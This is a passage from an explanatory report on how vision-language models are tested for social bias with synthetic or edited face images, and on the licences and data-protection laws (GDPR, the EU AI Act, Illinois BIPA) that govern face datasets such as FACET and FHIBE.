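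In both designs, the tester chooses the group instead of guessing it afterwards. Both can also supply images of groups that are rare in photograph collections, such as the intersectional group that has a single image in FACET.

### What a matched pair removes

Suppose a model estimates lawyers' salaries from their clothes alone. It predicts $90,000 for anyone in a suit and $60,000 for anyone else. If 80% of the men and 40% of the women in a set of real photographs wear suits, the model's average estimate is $84,000 for men and $72,000 for women, a gap of $12,000, even though it ignores faces.

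Now suppose the tester edits each photograph to produce a male and a female version. The clothes and room are the same in both versions, so the gap disappears. If a gap remained, it would have to come from the face or the editing. Images like these, which differ only in a chosen attribute, are called counterfactual images.

Xiang and colleagues looked for such causes in FHIBE by annotating hairstyle, pose and lighting. Matched pairs also control for differences that nobody thought to annotate. However, the pairs only measure the effect of the attribute that was changed. If an employer used this model on real photographs, women would still lose the $12,000, whatever caused the gap.

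### Two collections of generated people

*VLBiasBench* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) used pictures made with the open image generator SDXL to cover nine kinds of bias, including age, religion and disability, and two combinations. Each prompt named a group and included one of 30 descriptions of facial appearance, chosen at random so that people in the same group would not all look alike.

They then filtered the images in three stages. CLIP removed the few that didn't match their prompts, two other programs removed those with nudity or other unsafe content, and people removed those with defects such as extra fingers or fused limbs. Of the 67,468 images, 46,848 remained. They combined these with questions to make 128,342 test items.

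The filters removed 45% of the disability images, compared with 31% overall. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of images in that category, but the physical appearance category started with nearly as few and lost only 29%. Reviewers looking for malformed limbs may have removed some accurate pictures of disabled people.

The benchmark's multiple-choice questions resemble those in FairLens. Some include the information needed to answer them, and for the others the correct answer is "unknown". On the "unknown" questions, none of the 15 open models scored above 32%, while GPT-4o and Google's Gemini scored about 99%. But Gemini got only 55% of the answerable questions right, partly because it replied "unknown" even when that wasn't an option.

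For the open-ended questions, the model has to write a story based on the person's "racial information", preferably with some emotion. A program scores how positive each story is, and the researchers compare the average scores between groups. These prompts still require the model to infer a person's race, even though the people are invented.

For *SocialCounterfactuals*, Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) generated matched sets of images in which race or gender changes while the pose and background stay largely the same. Changing one word of a prompt usually changes the whole picture, so they reused the generator's links between words and parts of the image to limit the changes. They wrote 54,080 captions covering 260 occupations and generated 100 candidate images for each caption. After filtering, they kept 170,832 of the 5.4 million candidates, about 3%. In a sample of race and gender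 sets, the last filter raised the share of images that matched their captions from 90.8% to 97.5%.

They tested six models that match images with text, including CLIP. Given a neutral phrase such as "a doctor", each model retrieved as many images as there were groups, or 12 for six races and two genders. For each group, the researchers calculated:

skew = ln(group's share of the retrieved images ÷ group's equal share)

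If four of the 12 doctors are Indian men, their skew is ln(4) ≈ 1.39. A model's score for an occupation is the highest skew of any group.

Three of the models favoured Indian male doctors, and a fourth favoured Asian male doctors. CLIP retrieved slightly more women than men but no Black women. On the occupations set aside for testing, the average score for race and gender was 1.40 for the model ALIP and 1.02 for CLIP. Twelve images drawn at random would also score about 1.0, so CLIP's average alone is weak evidence of bias. But a model that ignored race and gender should score lower than a random draw, because it would tend to retrieve whole matched sets.

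### FOCUS and REFLECT

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind MultiBBQ, edited real photographs for *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*. Their image set, FOCUS, starts with eight photographs for each of six occupations: CEO, doctor, cook, nurse, teacher and lawyer. They used Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image to make ten versions of each photograph, showing a man and a woman from each of five apparent groups (White, Black, Asian, Latino and Middle Eastern), for a total of 480 images.

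REFLECT, the accompanying benchmark, has three tasks:

1. In the forced choice, the model sees two versions of one photograph. It must pick the person who appears to earn more, the one who appears more educated, or the one it would feel more comfortable asking for directions. The researchers swap the order and keep the result only if the model picks the same person both times.
2. In socioeconomic inference, the model sees one image and picks a salary bracket or an education level.
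3. In salary recommendation, the model gets an occupation, a short biography and a portrait, and names a salary in dollars. Every portrait appears with all 50 biographies for its occupation, so the biographies can't favour one group.

The researchers evaluated GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-VL2. DeepSeek chose the same option so often in the second task that its results there mean little. The detailed results cover the other four models for the forced choice, and only GPT-5, Gemini and Llama for salary recommendation.

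The table shows how one-sided the forced choices were, measured as the average share of wins for whichever group in each pair won more often. Random choices would produce about 56%.

| Model | Income | Education | Asking for directions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 92% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 89% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 | 89% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 88% | 75% | 79% |

In questions about income, the models favoured men over women, often White men in particular, and favoured almost every other group over Black women. When the question was whom to ask for directions, the models favoured women.

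### How the task changes the answer

GPT-5 tended to pick the man as more educated when it compared two images, but it gave women higher education levels when it rated one image at a time. A tester who used only one of these tasks could report a bias in either direction, depending on the task.

A forced choice can also make a tiny difference look large. A model that put one person's salary at $80,000 and another's at $80,100 would pick the second as the higher earner every time. The forced-choice prompts also included instructions to approximate how people in society might judge others, even if those judgments reflect stereotypes, so a model that accurately described other people's prejudice would look prejudiced itself. The results are good evidence that the models have learned the stereotypes, but weaker evidence that they would apply them unprompted.

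The other two tasks don't include that instruction, and their results are less clear. In the second task, all four models gave men higher salary brackets on average, and most non-White groups received lower ones than White people. But when Chen and colleagues resampled the photographs to estimate chance error, only one of the eight gender gaps (four models, two questions) was clearly different from zero, compared with four of the eight race gaps.

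The researchers also used Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how far each group's answers differed from the overall distribution, and it was clearly above zero in all eight cases. This is much weaker support than it sounds, because the divergence can't be negative and chance alone pushes it above zero.

Salary recommendation is the closest of the three to a real decision. Changing only the face changed the recommended salary, with the largest differences for CEOs. For Llama, the effect of race was statistically significant in all six occupations. For Gemini it was significant for cooks, nurses and teachers, and for GPT-5 only for doctors, so the large CEO gaps in those two models could be due to chance. None of the three models showed a significant gender effect across all occupations together. The biography gives a model real evidence about the candidate, which may reduce the influence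 of the face.

### Does anyone's privacy remain at stake?

A generated person has no religion or illness to disclose, so labeling the image can't expose anyone. *StylisticBias* (2026), a benchmark that varies one visual cue at a time, cites privacy, consent and the control that generated images allow in its response to critics who would prefer real photographs.

The argument assumes that the generator invents its faces. Generators learn from photographs of real people and may sometimes reproduce one of those faces. *SynthFaces* (2026), a large set of generated people, reports that its identities are separate from the real ones used in training. This is encouraging, but it applies to that project's method of creating identities, not to SDXL or the generator behind SocialCounterfactuals. The filters in those two projects screen for mismatched, unsafe or poor-quality images, not for faces that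 match real people.

Wang and colleagues argue that generated images prevent "data leakage", meaning that the tested models can't have seen the images during training. This helps keep the test valid, but it doesn't protect the people whose photographs were used to train the generator.

Edited photographs offer weaker protection. FOCUS began with 48 pictures of real people, and Chen and colleagues don't report asking them for consent. Under the editing prompt, clothing, body and surroundings stay unchanged, and the result must be "consistent with the original person's identity and age". A person edited to match their own group may still be recognisable. The other versions put a face of another apparent race or gender on a real person's body, and that person might object.

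### Whose idea of a group does the image show?

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that image generators often depict Asian people with small eyes and nurses as women. Their manual checks and random descriptions of faces reduce such patterns but can't guarantee that none remain.

The problem is worse for traits that a face doesn't show. For *VIGNETTE*, Raj, Wei and colleagues (2025) used the image generator FLUX to make pictures of people of many nationalities, religions and social positions doing everyday activities. They tried to exclude identities that no picture could show, such as a woman who has had an abortion, but they kept nationalities such as French and Greek. A generator can make someone look French only by relying on a stereotype. If a model then treats the "French" person differently, the tester learns how the model responds to FLUX's stereotype of French people. The benchmark's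 size doesn't solve this. Its more than 30 million images are pairings of about 12,000 pictures for each gender.

A person or a model must also judge whether the image shows the intended group. Howard and colleagues kept matched sets only if CLIP could detect the intended attributes in enough of the images. This removes failed images, but it also removes images of people whose race or gender is hard to tell, as it is for some real people. CLIP was also one of the models they tested, so it helped select its own test images. For FOCUS, GPT-4o's labels matched the intended race in 97.9% of a sample and the intended gender in all of it, but these labels still record perceived race and gender.

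Editing a photograph to change the person's demographic group can also change other features. In FOCUS, 12% of the images had a different facial expression from most versions of the same photograph. Excluding those images made little difference to the results on asking for directions. Mirroring the images, which shouldn't affect the answers, changed 18% of the salary answers, so single answers are unreliable even when group averages are fairly stable.

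The researchers also edited 12 of the photographs with a second tool, from OpenAI. Gemini's answers favoured the same gender with both tools in only half of the comparisons, which is no better than chance. Each tool produced only 20 images per occupation, so random variation could explain much of the disagreement, but the test gives little assurance that the direction of a gender gap doesn't depend on the editing tool.

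The researchers also tested whether mismatches between an edited face and an unedited body explained the gender gaps. They looked only at images where the edited face had the same gender as the person in the original, and the gaps remained. But this test compares men in some photographs with women in others, so it loses the matching that makes FOCUS useful, and clothing and background could again explain the difference.

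### The same models on real and synthetic images

Khazaie and colleagues chose real faces for FairLens to avoid a generator's biases and artefacts and to capture genuine variation between people. Defenders of synthetic images reply that real photographs distort results too. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) argues that face-centred synthetic images remove many misleading links between gender and background that are hard to control in real photographs. Cropping real photographs to the face, as in FairLens, also removes most of the background.

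Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing their generated people with FairFace photographs that had the same race or gender label. On the story task, the 17 models ranked almost identically with both sets of images, with correlations of 0.99 for both race and gender. The gaps were smaller with the real photographs, by about a third on average for race and a quarter for gender. The researchers suggest this is because FairFace has plain portraits, while their own images often show activities and backgrounds. If so, the scenes explain the smaller gaps better than the use of real people does.

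Accuracy on multiple-choice questions differed by about three points on average between generated images and real photographs, which Wang and colleagues describe as high consistency. But three versions of MiniGPT scored 7 to 15 points higher on real photographs. Generated images therefore seem adequate for ranking models that differ widely, but not for estimating how large a gap would be on real photographs.

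Repeating the story task with two newer generators also gave nearly the same rankings. The rankings are therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of SDXL, but they could still reflect stereotypes that all three generators share.

Howard and colleagues trained CLIP further on their generated sets to reduce its bias, then tested it on two collections of real photographs. Its skew fell from 0.269 to 0.219 on VisoGender and from 0.323 to 0.283 on PATA. The VisoGender reduction is 19%, although the paper gives 15%. Training on images of synthetic people therefore reduced bias on photographs of real ones, but it also lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, by about four points.

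Chen and colleagues compared Gemini's answers on FOCUS with its answers on the real photographs in VisBias. Salary answers differed more between groups on VisBias, as expected if clothing and background add to the gaps. But education answers differed more on FOCUS for Black, Latino and Middle Eastern people. The two sets show different people in partly different jobs, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of editing.

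A cleaner test would compare a model's answers about each original photograph with its answers about an edited version that keeps the same apparent race and gender. Any consistent difference would come from the editing. Chen and colleagues had the 48 originals but left them out of FOCUS. Researchers could run the same test on photographs of volunteers if they asked permission for the edits.

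## What do dataset licences and the law allow?

Volunteers who agree to appear in a benchmark can't monitor what later users do with the files. Those users must follow the law and the licence they accept when they download the dataset.

FACET and FHIBE both have evaluation-only licences, which allow people to test models on a dataset but not train them on it. The licences differ in most other ways.

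### FACET and FHIBE, clause by clause

Meta AI lets people use FACET's images and labels to measure how robust and fair vision models are, but only for non-commercial research. Sony AI's *Data Card* permits both commercial and research use of FHIBE, though the datasheet by Hutiri and Hoag lists many prohibitions. The table compares Meta AI's summary of the FACET licence with FHIBE's rules when it was released in 2025.

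| | FACET | FHIBE |
|---|---|---|
| Training models | Forbidden | Forbidden, except for tools that detect or reduce bias |
| Commercial use | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Re-identifying people | Not in the summary | Forbidden |
| Inferring traits | Not in the summary | Forbidden for gender, race, religion, political opinion and other group membership |
| Banned applications | Everything except testing robustness and fairness | Testing tools for biometric categorisation, emotion recognition, physiognomy, policing and some other high-risk uses |
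| Sharing | Not in the summary | Users may share new annotations but not the images |

A company that wants to check a product before selling it can therefore use FHIBE but not FACET. Meta AI still listed FACET as open access in September 2025, and researchers published new results on it in 2026.

Xiang and colleagues give two reasons for FHIBE's training ban. A model trained on the test images will score too well on them, which ruins the test. The ban is also meant to stop people from using the photographs to build software that predicts race, sexual orientation or criminality, or image generators that reproduce the participants' faces.

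The exception for bias tools could undermine the second aim, because the FairFace classifier, which guesses people's race and gender, is a bias-detection tool when a fairness researcher uses it. However, the separate ban on inferring traits seems to rule out training such a classifier on FHIBE, since it would be trained to predict participants' ancestry or pronouns.

The banned applications include some where bias does the most harm. Hutiri and Hoag list education, work, immigration and law among the settings where users may not test certain high-risk tools. A developer can use FHIBE to check whether a camera detects everyone equally well, but probably not to check whether recruitment software treats candidates equally. Nobody could use it to repeat Gender Shades either, because a gender classifier performs biometric categorisation, meaning that it sorts people into groups by their physical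 features.

One argument for this restriction is that participants may not want their faces used to improve a gender classifier. But Xiang's argument about being "mis-seen" also applies. If companies keep selling gender classifiers, the restriction leaves auditors with test sets whose subjects never consented.

### Why could Sony test CLIP on gender?

FHIBE's creators appear to have done what the datasheet forbids when they tested CLIP. They compared the model's choice of gendered descriptions with participants' pronouns, which, read literally, is both predicting participants' gender and evaluating a model that sorts people by appearance.

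The paper doesn't address the conflict. It comes closest to an explanation when it discusses the questions that the researchers asked BLIP-2. Xiang and colleagues call such tasks highly problematic and write that they "do not condone the use of these tasks outside of bias detection". They used the answers as evidence about the model, not the people.

The same reasoning could cover the CLIP test, since the datasheet permits use for "fairness purposes". Sony also owns the dataset, so the licence it grants to others need not bind its own researchers. And CLIP is a general model that nobody sells as a gender classifier. These defences are reasonable, but none appears in the datasheet, which bans inference and states no exception for measuring bias.

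An outside researcher who wanted to repeat the test would have to guess whether Sony allowed it. A cautious university lawyer might say no, and a published finding would then go unchecked. A clearer rule would let researchers compare a model's predictions with the labels and publish error rates for groups, but forbid them to keep or publish predictions about individuals.

### The move to Mozilla

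In 2026, Sony moved FHIBE to Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where organisations share datasets under their own conditions. Sony's *Website Terms of Use* (2026), dated October 8, ended the licences of everyone who had downloaded FHIBE from the old site. These users must delete every copy. Anyone who still needs the dataset can download it from the new platform and accept the licence there.

Sony gives no reason for ending the old licences and doesn't mention withdrawn consent, so the order is not evidence that any participants withdrew. A simpler explanation is that Sony wanted all users under one set of terms after changing hosts.

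Even so, the order serves the same purpose as FHIBE's withdrawal procedure, which also relies on users to delete old copies. Users who obey the October order and download FHIBE again will have only Sony's current version, which excludes pictures of anyone Sony has removed. Users who miss the order may keep those pictures. The October terms don't mention emailing past users, and few people reread the terms of a website they no longer use.

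Contacting past users may get harder with time. Under Sony AI's *Privacy Policy* of November 2025, the company normally keeps a downloader's details for up to two years after they close their account and stop communicating. FHIBE's limit for keeping a participant's data is 20 years. If a participant withdraws in the tenth year, Sony may have long since deleted the addresses it needs to notify past downloaders.

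Withdrawals also make research results harder to compare. Because Sony replaces withdrawn photographs where it can, a model's score can change between versions of the dataset even if the model hasn't changed. Researchers must delete the old version, so they can't then check how much of the difference comes from the change in photographs.

When FHIBE came out, the old site gave users access as soon as they had registered and accepted the terms. Mozilla Foundation (2026) announced in May that uploaders to the new host could now review and approve each request before the download starts. If Sony uses this feature, it can turn away people who state an unsuitable purpose, but people who lie about their purpose could still get access.

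Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Service* (2025), which predate FHIBE's arrival on the platform, add further rules. The platform doesn't license datasets, so users get their rights from the provider, here Sony. The terms forbid re-identifying the people in any dataset. They also forbid hosting a copy elsewhere unless the provider's licence allows it. If the platform terminates a user's account, the user must generally delete the data.

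### Copies that a licence can't reach

A licence is a contract, so it binds only the people who accept it. If a researcher gives FHIBE to a colleague who has never seen the terms, the researcher has broken them, but the colleague isn't bound by them. Sony could still assert its ownership of the images, but it probably wouldn't find out, because it doesn't track what users do with the files.

The participants are not parties to Sony's contract with the downloader, so they may have to rely on Sony to enforce it.

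If a developer trains a model on FHIBE in breach of the licence, deleting the photographs afterwards does not remove what the model learned from them.

Creators have withdrawn seven of the 27 older datasets that Xiang and colleagues compared with FHIBE, but altered copies of some retracted datasets still circulate.

Licences are still useful despite these limits. Most universities and large companies have lawyers and care about their reputations, so a clear prohibition will stop many of them. It will do much less to stop fraudsters or police states, the users who could harm participants most.

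### European data protection law

Unlike a licence, a law can bind people who never accepted it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers photographs of recognisable people, with or without their names. Article 9 forbids the processing of certain special categories of data unless one of ten exceptions applies. The categories are:

- data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership
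- genetic data, and biometric data used to identify a person uniquely
- data about health, sex life or sexual orientation

A photograph doesn't automatically belong to a special category, although it usually shows something about a person's ethnic origin. It counts as biometric data only when someone processes it with technology that can identify or verify the person. Labels can bring a photograph into a special category. Age and gender are not special categories, but FHIBE's ancestry labels very likely reveal ethnic origin, which is one, and so would FairFace's race labels if they were accurate. FACET's skin-tone labels are harder to classify because Gustafson and colleagues warn against treating skin tone as race.

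Under Article 9 of the GDPR, data that reveal a sensitive trait only indirectly can need the same protection as a direct statement of it. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online. It held that a partner's name could fall under Article 9 because readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it.

Explicit consent is one of the exceptions, and FHIBE's creators designed their consent form around the GDPR. The creators of a scraped dataset need a different exception. One covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. But a person who posts a holiday picture hasn't clearly published their ethnic origin, and often someone else posted the picture. Another exception covers scientific research, if EU or national law provides a legal basis and safeguards.

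The GDPR also explains much of FHIBE's withdrawal procedure. People must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, though withdrawing it doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. An organisation that erases someone's data must tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Sony can tell registered users, at least while it has their addresses. If anyone can download a collection without registering, its creators don't know whom to tell.

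### What the AI Act bans and permits

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that sort individuals by biometric data to work out their race, sexual orientation or sex life, what they believe in religion, philosophy or politics, or whether they belong to a trade union. Anthropic's usage policy has nearly the same list. Neither list includes age or gender. The Act classes systems that infer other sensitive or protected attributes from biometric data as high-risk and sets requirements for their data quality, documentation and human oversight.

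The ban has an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets. A researcher who uses software to label the apparent race of people in a test set, to balance it, has a good claim to this exception. Girrbach and colleagues labelled nearly 200 million people in scraped web images. Because the exception requires lawful acquisition, whether it would cover such a project depends partly on whether collecting the images complied with the GDPR.

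Asking a finished model to guess people's race differs from labelling a dataset. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research and most testing before a product goes on the market. These exemptions less clearly cover an audit of a product already on sale, even if the auditor only wants to compare error rates.

The Act defines biometric categorisation systems by their purpose, which must be to assign people to categories on the basis of their biometric data. A commercial gender classifier meets that definition, but CLIP arguably doesn't, because it matches any image with any text. If Sony meant the term in this sense, its test of CLIP didn't break the ban on evaluating categorisation tools, but the datasheet's separate ban on predicting gender would still apply.

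A further provision, Article 10(5), permits what the GDPR would otherwise make difficult. Providers of high-risk systems may process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must meet several conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. The provider limits reuse of the data and protects them with strong security, such as pseudonyms.
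3. Only authorised people have access, and the provider keeps a record of it.
4. Nobody outside the organisation receives the data.
5. The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.
6. The provider records why it needed the data.

The dispute over synthetic images matters legally because of the first condition. If generated faces can reveal a model's bias as well as real ones, a provider can't use this permission to collect data on real people's race. VLBiasBench's generated faces poorly predicted the size of gaps on real photographs, so a provider who needs to know that size can argue for using real data.

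The fourth condition rules out using Article 10(5) for a public benchmark. A company could rely on the article to label its own test photographs by ethnicity and keep the labels in-house, but it couldn't release them for others to check. A benchmark like FHIBE needs explicit consent or some other exception.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing this provision as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The draft moved the permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to other AI systems and models, and to organisations that deploy AI as well as those that provide it. This would help developers of ordinary vision-language models, many of which are not high-risk systems. The draft also replaced "strictly necessary" with "necessary", which would make it easier to justify collecting sensitive data when a less intrusive test was available.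 The draft is not binding, so developers have to follow the text that the European Parliament and the Council adopt.

### Illinois and face geometry

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is narrower. It protects biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and scans of "hand or face geometry", regardless of what anyone infers from them, and doesn't list sensitive traits. Before a company collects one of these identifiers, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data within three years of its last contact with the person.

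People can sue without showing any harm beyond the violation. They can claim $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly. A 2024 amendment limits each person to one award when a company repeatedly collects the same identifier in the same way.

Photographs are not biometric identifiers under the Act. Several federal courts have rejected companies' argument that measurements taken from photographs should also be exempt. Storing photographs of faces for a fairness benchmark is therefore less legally risky than measuring the faces in them.

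### Diversity in Faces

IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset, released in January 2019, described the faces in about a million Flickr photographs. The descriptions included distances and ratios between points such as the eyes, nose and chin. These measurements stood in for race labels and made the dataset look much more like a collection of face geometry.

The photographs carried Creative Commons licences, which photographers use to let others reuse their work. These licences can't provide the written release that Illinois requires from the person pictured, who may not be the photographer or even know the picture exists. An evaluation-only licence from IBM wouldn't have provided that release either, because it would only have restricted the people who received the dataset.

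Two Illinois residents whose photographs were in the dataset sued IBM in 2020, and a federal court in Illinois allowed claims against the company to go ahead. The residents also sued companies that had obtained the dataset, including Microsoft and Amazon. A federal court in Washington State ruled for both companies in October 2022, in *Vance v. Microsoft* and *Vance v. Amazon*. The Illinois law applies only if the relevant conduct took place mainly in Illinois, and the companies' staff had downloaded and examined the files elsewhere.

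The courts decided those cases on geographic grounds and didn't establish that a company may use face measurements without a release just to evaluate them. Microsoft and Amazon had spent more than two years in court over a dataset that IBM had offered to make face analysis fairer. That gives other companies a reason to avoid public face datasets altogether, and those that do may end up not checking their models for bias.

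### Four excluded states

Residents of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington could not take part in FHIBE. Hutiri and Hoag list this rule, but neither they nor Xiang and colleagues explain it.

Biometric law is a likely reason. Texas and Washington have statutes on biometric data, and California's general privacy law gives such data extra protection. But strict law can't be the whole explanation, because Sony did collect photographs in the EU and designed its consent process to comply with the GDPR.

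The cost of a mistake may explain the difference, at least for Illinois. If 100 residents each won $5,000 because of a flaw in the consent form, Sony would owe $500,000, more than the $308,500 it spent collecting all the images. Under the GDPR, people who sue for compensation have to prove they suffered damage, though regulators can impose large fines. FHIBE's retention limit of 20 years would also be hard to reconcile with the Illinois deadline of three years after the last contact.

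More than a quarter of the US population lives in the four excluded states. North America supplied only 6% of FHIBE's images, and the exclusion makes this small sample less representative of the continent. A developer who wants to test a model on consenting people from Los Angeles, Chicago or Houston would need another dataset, such as the first Casual Conversations, which Meta recorded in five US cities.
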